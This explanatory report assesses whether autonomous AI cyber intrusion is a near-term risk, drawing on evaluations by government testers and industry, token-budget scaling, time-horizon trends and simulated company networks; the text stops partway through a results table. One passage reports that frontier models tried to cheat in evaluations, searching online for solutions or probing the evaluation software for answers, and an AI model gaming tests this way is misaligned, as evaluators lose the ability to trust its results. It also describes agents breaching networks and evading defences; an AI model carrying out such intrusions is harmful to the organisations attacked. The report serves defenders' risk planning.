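# Is autonomous AI cyber intrusion a near-term risk for security teams? The evidence on capability and inference budgets

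## What agentic intrusion is and what would make it a near-term risk

Agentic intrusion is a break-in to a computer system in which an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps itself. The agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, connected to software that lets it take actions such as running programs, opening web pages and reading files. Unlike the human intruders and automatic tools that security teams have long faced, an agent can enter a network nobody described to it in advance, try something, read the result and try something else for as long as somebody pays for the computation. The risk therefore depends on both how skilled the models are and how much computation an attacker uses on each attempt.

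### The stages of an intrusion

An organisation's network is a set of computers, accounts and services that trust one another to different degrees. For example, a laptop in the sales office may be able to open shared files but not change the payroll. An intruder starts outside the network with no access and wants something deep inside it, such as customer records to sell or control of enough machines to demand a ransom.

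Security writers divide the steps in between in various ways. The best-known scheme is the "kill chain" that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), an introduction for businesses from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has a simpler one with four stages. The attacker first surveys the target for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses such as a flaw in a program, a legitimate feature open to misuse, or a mistake by a user. The second stage is delivery, in which the attacker gets to a point where the weakness is within reach. The third is the breach, which gives the attacker some unauthorised access, and in the fourth the attacker uses that access. For judging AI agents, it helps to split the last stage into moving further through the network and reaching the goal, because the first foothold (one account or one machine) is rarely what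 the attacker came for.

A persistent attacker repeats these stages many times, since each new machine is a new place to survey from. An attack path is the sequence of weaknesses that connects the starting point to the goal. The attacker needs only one path, but every step in it has to work. A defender who fixes one of the weaknesses, or notices the intruder partway through, stops that attempt.

The NCSC also distinguishes untargeted attackers, who go after as many systems as possible, from targeted ones, who want a particular organisation and may prepare for months. Both usually start with tools that anyone can find on the internet, which work because so many organisations neglect basic security measures. An agent could therefore do damage without discovering anything new. It need not be very reliable either. A criminal with a list of thousands of organisations could make good use of an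 agent that failed against nineteen in twenty, though it would be little use to a spy with one target.

### What an agent adds

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes agentic AI as a language model combined with a planning loop, tools, memory and feedback. The model writes a plan, picks a tool, uses it, evaluates the result and chooses the next step, then repeats the loop. The software around the model, called the scaffold, passes the model's commands to the tools, keeps notes for it and lets it continue over many steps. A good scaffold matters because a model that loses track of which machines it has already examined will look less skilled than it is.

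Older automation stopped short of this. A conventional scanner works through a fixed list of checks and hands a person the results, and the person works out what to do about them. With an agent, some or all of that judgement moves into the software. How much of it moves varies a great deal, and the phrase "AI attack" covers at least three arrangements:

- A human asks a model for help. The model explains an error message or drafts some code, and the human runs the intrusion.
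- A human directs an agent at key points. The agent does most of the work, while the human picks the target, approves certain steps and puts the agent back on track when it gets stuck.
- An agent works alone. A human supplies a goal, and the agent continues until it succeeds, gives up or exhausts its budget.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars into a finer scale, from no tools to a system that needs no human in any conditions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also uses a finer scale, from AI as a tool, through AI as an equal collaborator, to full autonomy, and adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Three degrees are enough for a security team. Agentic intrusion includes the directed agent and the lone agent. It excludes the human with a helpful chatbot, though that human may well be a more dangerous attacker than before.

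The line between directing an agent and leaving it alone is blurry. Published accounts sometimes give the share of the work that the AI did, but this is a poor guide to its autonomy, because a human who made three decisions out of a thousand may have made the three that the agent would have got wrong. A more useful measure is how much human time each intrusion takes. An attacker who must spend an hour on each target can manage 40 in a 40-hour week. At five minutes each, the same attacker can manage 480. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, says that full automation would remove the human bottleneck and could let attackers work at much greater scale. Attackers can get a good part of that gain while a human is still involved.

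### Tokens, budgets and the search for a path

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. An agent's plans, its commands and the output it reads back all consist of tokens, so a token count is the usual measure of how much work the agent has done. The inference budget is the computation an agent may use on one attempt at a task, counted in tokens, turns of the loop or money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *More compute, more capability* gives a rough rule that, in cyber and software work, an agent needs thousands of tokens for something a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

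An attacker can use an inference budget for one long attempt, which gives the agent room to explore and correct its mistakes, or divide it among several shorter attempts in the hope that one succeeds. In either case, searching for an attack path can use up much of the budget.

Suppose a path has six steps, and at each step five moves look plausible but only one works. There are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible routes. An agent that learned only at the end whether a route had worked might have to try thousands of them. An agent that can tell after each step whether it worked needs at most 5 × 6 = 30 tries. Real networks fall between these two cases, because a step can succeed and still lead to a dead end, and because the agent isn't told how long the path is. Checking still matters a lot, because it lets the agent keep the steps that worked and use extra computation on the next one.

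Intrusion lends itself to such checks. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has argued that attackers have a clear measure of success because an exploit (code that makes use of a vulnerability) either works or does not. Automated tools handle that kind of signal well, and defensive work often lacks one. This fits with AISI's finding across several fields that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. Larger budgets have also raised scores in AISI's cyber tests.

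A larger inference budget lets an agent make more attempts, but they will all fail if no attack route exists. On a monitored network, each failed attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice.

### Five conditions

A capability is production-relevant if it works on software and networks of the kind organisations run. Breaking into a company server that has missed two years of security updates qualifies, even if it takes no great skill. Solving a puzzle with one planted weakness, on a machine with no other users, is not enough by itself, however hard the puzzle is.

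Near-term means within a security team's planning cycle of one to two years, about the time it takes to win a budget, hire people and replace an old system. Counted from December 2026, that period ends around December 2028. The NCSC used the term similarly in January 2024, for an assessment that looked two years ahead. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, covers a period of roughly the same length, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* looks ahead to 2028.

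The question then breaks into five conditions:

1. An agent can complete the chain of steps.
2. Attackers can afford it.
3. Attackers can obtain a model that does it.
4. It works against defended networks.
5. Attackers are using it.

Completing the whole chain is harder than performing each step separately. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and must complete ten steps without retries, it finishes about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Retries raise that figure but cost money, so the useful measure is cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs $50. If one attempt in ten works, each success costs $500. That is a trivial expense for attacking a bank, but perhaps too much for attacking a corner shop. The cost per success falls when tokens get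 cheaper or models waste fewer of them.

An attacker needs access to a model as well as the money to pay for it. Developers use cyber safeguards (refusals, automatic classifiers, monitoring and account bans) and may restrict their strongest models to chosen customers. None of these measures apply to someone running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. Defended networks are hardest to break into when they have an active defender, a person or system that watches the network and responds while the intrusion is under way.

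For an organisation to be at risk, these conditions have to hold together. The attacker must be able to get a model that can complete the chain against that organisation's defences, at a price the attacker will pay. Evidence about different systems doesn't establish this, for example if one model completes the chain but is restricted, another is freely available, and a third is cheap to run.

Use differs from the other four conditions because a team can have good reason to prepare for attacks that nobody has yet carried out, so long as the other four hold or soon will. Evidence that attackers have already carried them out would show that the preparation is late.

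### Already here, or overstated?

Some officials regard the question of timing as settled. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is already beginning to reshape the threat, more by increasing the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks than by changing what attackers want. A December 2026 blog post, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, says progress at the frontier "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. On this view, tests may be too reassuring, because a test cuts the agent off when its budget runs out, while a real attacker can keep paying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outside groups have reportedly used better scaffolds to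 draw more cyber skill out of some models than pre-release testing had measured.

The opposing view is that tests overstate what agents can do. The same report warns that a model may have seen the test material during training. Many exercises also guarantee that a solution exists, a large hint that attackers on real networks don't get. Evaluators remove obstacles on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Testing this way is sensible for finding the worst a model could do, but it poorly predicts what a criminal with an ordinary account will achieve.

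Sceptics can draw on the NCSC too. In the attacks it has seen, the agency found no new kinds of weakness and considered the activity noisy and easy to detect. It judged that good basic practice would prevent nearly all of it, though it expects that future tools may be quieter. It also thinks defenders keep the structural advantage if they invest in monitoring and changing the environment they own (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

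Much of this disagreement comes from people having different organisations in mind. A firm with forgotten servers open to the internet could face the risk today even if a firm that updates its software quickly and monitors its network does not. No single test score can describe the risk to both.

### Which evidence bears on which condition

The two main kinds of test are narrow cyber tasks and cyber ranges. A narrow cyber task is a self-contained exercise in one security skill, with a result the tester can check. A cyber range is a simulated network on which researchers can safely run a whole multi-step attack. Other evidence comes from work on real software and live systems, a handful of accidents in which agents under test reached outside targets, and reports of actual attacks.

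| Condition | Most direct evidence | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the chain | Cyber ranges; narrow cyber tasks for the separate skills | The designer has made sure that a path exists |
| Affording it | Token counts and prices from tests | A real attacker's success rate may be much lower |
| Obtaining a model | Terms of access, tests of safeguards, the skill of open-weight models | Access can change from one month to the next |
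| Defended networks | Ranges with an active defender; work on live systems; accidents during tests | Few cases, and defences vary widely |
| Use | Reports from developers, government agencies and victims | Investigators often cannot tell what part AI played |

Official assessments and practitioners' risk models mostly combine these kinds of evidence, although the NCSC also draws on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

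One well-documented use of AI for agentic intrusion shows that all the other conditions held at once, at least for that attacker, model and victim. A lack of such cases is much weaker evidence that the conditions don't hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that incident reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, and that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection. Developers see only the misuse that passes through their own services, so they miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware.

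## Tests of single skills, and how results grow with the token budget

### AISI's narrow task suite

The most detailed public record of how AI agents perform on single cyber skills comes from AISI, which has tested models on such skills since 2023. Each task in its narrow suite is a capture-the-flag exercise. The agent must exploit a weakness in a small simulated environment to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers that it submits as proof. The string is either right or wrong, so scoring requires no judgement.

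AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the skills involved: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking web applications, and cryptography. The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI uses 70 of them, at four levels of difficulty, to compare new models with old ones.

| Level | Who could typically solve it | Tasks |
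|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background, such as a data analyst, but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 years or more | 8 |

Models have improved quickly at these levels. In late 2023 they completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Two years later the best models completed half of them. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and AISI tested the first one that could that year. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks for that model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

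Those expert-level attempts had up to 50 million tokens each, twenty times the allowance in AISI's tests at the two easier levels. The 73% is therefore a result for an agent with a large budget. It also comes from few tasks. If there were eight at expert level, as in the 70-task subset, passing or failing one would change the average by about 12 points.

### How a time horizon is fitted

Scores at four levels are hard to turn into a trend, so AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete alone.

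The first step is to give every task a human time. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The next is to run the model on all the tasks. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluator fits a logistic curve for each agent, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

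odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the task's human time, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model reaches 80% on tasks of 30 minutes and only 20% on tasks of eight hours. An 80% horizon is thus always shorter than a 50% horizon for the same model, often by a lot, and comparing one group's 80% figure with another's 50% figure is a common way to go wrong.

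AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. AISI adds that human time is an inexact guide to how hard a task is for a model, because models fail at some tasks people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

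AISI estimates the rate of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of models that were the best available when they were released. The doubling time is how long the curve takes to double.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling about every eight months. The horizon at 50% success had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The revised estimate uses the horizon at 80% success and a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

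Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. In May AISI said it could not yet tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of an even faster trend.

Other groups have found similar rates with different tasks. AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for software work has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, though METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019. Peters's *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) describes a June 2025 analysis that applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. A later study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

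| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | From early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | Up to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, long run | Software | 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
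| METR's data, as analysed by AISI | Software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The estimated growth rates agree much better than the horizons themselves. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, at about the time AISI's figure passed an hour. He gave each model one attempt at each task, which probably explains part of the gap, and the tasks also differed. A claim that a model can do three-hour cyber tasks therefore means little unless it specifies the task set and test conditions. The evidence for the growth rate is stronger, at least up to early 2026.

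Even the estimated pace rests on little data from the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. METR has human timings for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and it found its trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. Each trend line also uses few models, but when AISI left out one model at a time, the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

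A more serious difficulty is that the suite is too easy for the best models. Fitting the curve depends on finding the task length at which a model starts to fail, and the suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. Neither model failed often enough for anyone to say where its horizon lies. AISI keeps the cap partly because, without it, success rates on the suite are too high to calculate horizons at all.

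Agents also sometimes try to get the flag by breaking the rules of the exercise, and sometimes succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs, such as by searching the internet for a solution or probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, no successful cheating remains in the published scores. However, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

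### What a larger budget buys

Evaluators set budgets low to keep tests cheap and comparable. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a budget of about $3 per challenge as common in earlier studies. Low budgets did little harm for years because earlier agents lost track of what they had found or could not recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly prolonged failed attempts.

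In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive security skills, checked whether low budgets were still harmless. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Both used a form of compaction, which replaces the older part of an agent's history with a summary so the run can continue after the history outgrows what the model can hold at once.

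AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Older models also benefited, but less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

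Fifty million tokens is roughly the text of several hundred books, but most of it is text the model rereads. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full paper on the subject, counts everything the model takes in as well as everything it writes. An agent generally takes in its whole working history again at each turn, so one with a history of 100,000 tokens uses 50 million in 500 turns. Developers usually charge less for text that a model has just processed, which helps explain why the runs were cheap. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100.

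AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens allowed. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, whether from 2 million tokens to 4 million or from 20 million to 40 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings (log₂ 25), and success rises by 25 points, which is about 5.4 points per doubling.

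At 5.4 percentage points per doubling, raising the success rate from 30% to 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or about 13 times the token budget. The agent would need about 660 million tokens per attempt, and if the bill grew in proportion from AISI's $10 average, each attempt would cost about $130. AISI chose the two starting figures as an illustration, and the trend can't continue indefinitely because success rates can't exceed 100%. But AISI did observe steady gains as budgets grew exponentially.

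### Longer horizons and a steeper trend

AISI followed this up in mid-2026 with a study of how test results depend on the amount of computation an agent may use. The paper, by McFadyen and colleagues, covers ten models on 71 of the cyber tasks. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token cap, although the threshold for "still improving" was low, at one percentage point for a tenfold increase in budget.

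AISI then used the completed runs to recalculate the time horizons at different token budgets, counting a success only if the agent had reached it within the budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it comes from extending the fitted curve past the longest task in the suite. AISI had also said in May that horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap were impossible to calculate. The later study estimates them with a penalised fit, a statistical method that holds the curve to a plausible shape where the data alone would not determine it. It is safe to say that the horizon is well over the length of nearly every task in the suite, but these tasks cannot distinguish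 14 hours from, say, 10 or 25.

Progress also appears faster with a larger budget. For models released over the preceding year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Both ranges are well below the February estimate of 4.7 months, or about 143 days. The later calculation covers a shorter and more recent period, which includes GPT-5.5.

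For a security team planning a year or two ahead, this spread in doubling times matters more than any single horizon. Over five months, a horizon roughly doubles if its doubling time is 4.7 months, but grows tenfold if it is 45 days. The evidence for the 45-day rate is too thin to extend it for two years, since it comes from one year's models and a test suite they had nearly exhausted. It still weakens the case for any plan based on the eight-month figure.

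A token cap hides much of what models can do because it cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine the time horizon. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI looked for the successful run by any agent that used the fewest tokens. These minimums rose with the time a human would need, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task eight times as long needs roughly four to eight times the tokens. (AISI's rule of thumb for minutes, hours and weeks of work implies a steeper increase, so it is good only for rough orders of magnitude.) On The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested finished with a budget under 30 million tokens.

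McFadyen and colleagues also divided newer models' improvement into reach (solving a task in at least two of five attempts), reliability (solving it more often once it is within reach) and efficiency (using fewer tokens to solve it). Most of the improvement across their benchmarks came from reach and reliability. Efficiency also improved significantly on the cyber tasks, more than on any other benchmark in the comparison. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

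### One long attempt or many short ones

The AISI model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. An attacker with 50 million tokens could make one long attempt or 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵), compared with 30% for the single long attempt.

That calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true. An average of 5% could mean that the agent always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen. Restarting would then not help, because the tasks it fails would need a longer single attempt than 2 million tokens allow.

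McFadyen and colleagues measured where actual results fall between these extremes, but only on their five non-cyber benchmarks. They compared one deep attempt with ten attempts that split the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, splitting the budget raised success from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where an agent works at a command line and its actions change the machine it works on, splitting raised success only from 66% to 72%, and only when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens. Newer models also tended to gain less from restarts than older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench when its budget was split.

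Cyber tasks are much more like TerminalBench than like an exam. An agent that has spent an hour learning how a system works loses that knowledge when it restarts. Long attempts therefore probably matter for hard targets, and much of the benefit of restarting is probably a second chance after an early mistake.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposed cost per success as the measure of whether an attack makes economic sense. If an agent makes ten runs at $10 each and three succeed, the total is $100 and each success costs about $33.

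Ten runs give only a rough estimate. Three successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and so with a cost per success between about $15 and $150. AISI similarly warns that the samples behind its own curves are large enough to show that budget matters but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

AISI and Irregular expected the cost per success to fall and then rise as the budget per run grows, and their data on difficult challenges followed that pattern. With a tiny budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the money is wasted. A larger budget lets some runs finish. Beyond a certain point, most of the runs still going are hopeless because the agent has made a fatal error, followed a dead end or met a problem it cannot solve with any budget.

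If raising the limit to $50 in the earlier example of ten $10 runs brought one more success, the three early successes would still cost at most $10 each. The fourth would cost up to $50, and the six failures would cost the full $50 each. The total would be up to $380 for four successes, or $95 per success, nearly three times the earlier figure.

The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can be small. AISI's illustrative model uses 40 million tokens per success when the limit is 2 million per attempt (2 million ÷ 0.05), against 167 million when the limit is 50 million and every run uses all of it (50 million ÷ 0.30). If successful runs stop early, the second figure falls only to about 130 million. When the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget and every run uses its full budget, tokens per success are lowest where the success rate equals the gain per doubling of the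 budget divided by the natural logarithm of 2. In this example, that is a success rate of about 8%, at roughly 3 million tokens per attempt.

An attacker with thousands of interchangeable targets has reason to try each one briefly and move on, so evaluations at modest budgets may describe that attacker fairly well. The high-budget results are the relevant ones for an attacker who needs to get into one particular organisation and so has to spend more tokens on it.

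### How far the results carry over to risk

Success rises with the token budget, and budgets are cheap, but there are good reasons to doubt that the risk to real organisations depends mostly on how much attackers choose to spend.

Extra tokens help only with some kinds of work. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues found that every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. Extra tokens help mainly where an agent can check its own work, which is possible in only some parts of an intrusion. An agent can't check, for example, its judgment of which of 40 file servers holds anything worth stealing, or of whether an administrator has noticed something odd.

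In narrow tasks, the agent also learns at once whether its flag is correct, whereas on a real network nobody confirms its results. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and only 9 when it was not. But on TerminalBench, which is closer to cyber work, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant difference in eventual success between the two conditions. A machine's responses to commands already provide much of the feedback an agent needs.

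If each 5 points of success costs twice as much as the last 5, spending more on a fixed model at a fixed token price soon becomes a poor way to attack anyone. But neither models nor prices have stayed fixed. Each time the price of tokens halves, an attacker can double the token budget for the same money and gain about 5 more points. A model that needs half the tokens has the same effect. Because token prices are falling exponentially, the success rate an attacker can get for a fixed sum rises steadily.

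Better scaffolds also reduce the number of tokens an agent needs, without any new model. In tests reported in December 2025, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, and the improved agent reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one had needed. At that success rate, the saving is equivalent to nearly three doublings of the token budget. Defenders who rely on token costs to limit attacks are assuming that attackers won't make similar improvements.

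Larger token budgets may help defenders less than attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares the two sides by estimating what completed runs would have scored under lower spending limits. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, success rose with the budget, though very unevenly. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation, more spending and more tool use did not meaningfully improve results, and the top-scoring model was among the cheaper ones to run. One benchmark is weak evidence about defence in general, but the result is consistent with the idea that attackers get clearer signals of success than defenders do.

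Because every task in the suite has a solution, a success rate that rises with the token budget is good evidence that a larger budget makes the agent more capable. But it provides little information about how often real targets have a vulnerability for the agent to find.

### Results from the second half of 2026

The newest models in AISI's time-horizon estimates date from the first half of 2026, and the publications AISI had listed by late October include no later estimate. Evidence on newer models comes mainly from developers and the firms they work with.

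OpenAI (2026) reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests) that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the strongest models in cyber that the company had released, matching or exceeding Claude Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests. Both system cards indicate that skills kept improving after AISI's last estimate, but they don't use a common scale that would show how fast.

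AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have a possible replacement for the time horizon. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into a single score, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if its score were 400 points higher. The score doesn't depend on estimates of how long a task takes a person, but it still requires tasks that the best models sometimes fail.

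Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working exploit. The leading models tested reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did not reach it on any.

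Models can now solve nearly all the challenges in easier test sets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once. On a harder set built from real software and hardware, its successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Such efficiency gains help offset the logarithmic relationship between token budget and results, in which each further improvement requires multiplying the budget. Astra's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. In evasion, or getting past defensive measures, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model.

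## Tests on simulated company networks

An agent that solves every exercise in a narrow test suite can still fail to break into a company network, where it must also choose which machines to pursue, remember what it learned on earlier ones, and notice when a plan has stopped working. AISI notes that real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

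Cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which evaluators run whole attacks, test whether an agent can manage this.

### What a range adds to single tasks

Much of the difficulty comes from how far apart related steps can be. An agent may find a login that is useless on the machine where it found it but needed eight hours later, so it has to keep a note. Mistakes also last longer than in a narrow task, where they spoil only one short exercise, because the agent has to keep working in the simulated network it has damaged.

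Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* gives an agent multi-stage scenarios and measures whether the agent can plan the whole operation, choose well between possible routes, keep to the task's constraints, and recover when the network is not in the state it expected. Irregular measured an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

The same two models performed almost equally on Irregular's individual network-attack exercises, although the newer one was about twice as likely to finish a longer operation. Testing only on those exercises would have shown little of this improvement.

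### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The designers planted a route for the agent to find. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. Because AISI knows the steps in advance, it can count how many a failed run completed.

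In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, which means the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, more than half the chain. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

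AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, becoming the second model to complete the range. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily produce a gap between three successes and six, so results on The Last Ones alone don't show that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the older one.

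AISI's Cooling Tower range provided better evidence. It simulates operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as industrial plant. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete the range. The newer version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI could infer little about the first version's skill with industrial equipment from its failure, because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections.

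Simple arithmetic helps explain why ranges can go from unsolved to solved so quickly. Suppose an agent has the same chance of getting past each of 32 steps and cannot retry. It needs a 96.3% chance at each step to finish 3 times in 10 (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and 98.4% to finish 6 times in 10. In real runs, agents do retry and some steps are much harder than others, but a small improvement at each step can still make a large difference to how often an agent finishes. The average number of steps completed is therefore a steadier measure of progress than the completion rate.

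In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once someone had given it network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The range's protections include security software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators' most sensitive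 work.

The larger change from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route for the agents to find, and the designers tried not to leave one by accident. They told the agents to gain administrator control of the company's research systems but gave them no hints and no internet access.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range without human help in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

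| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
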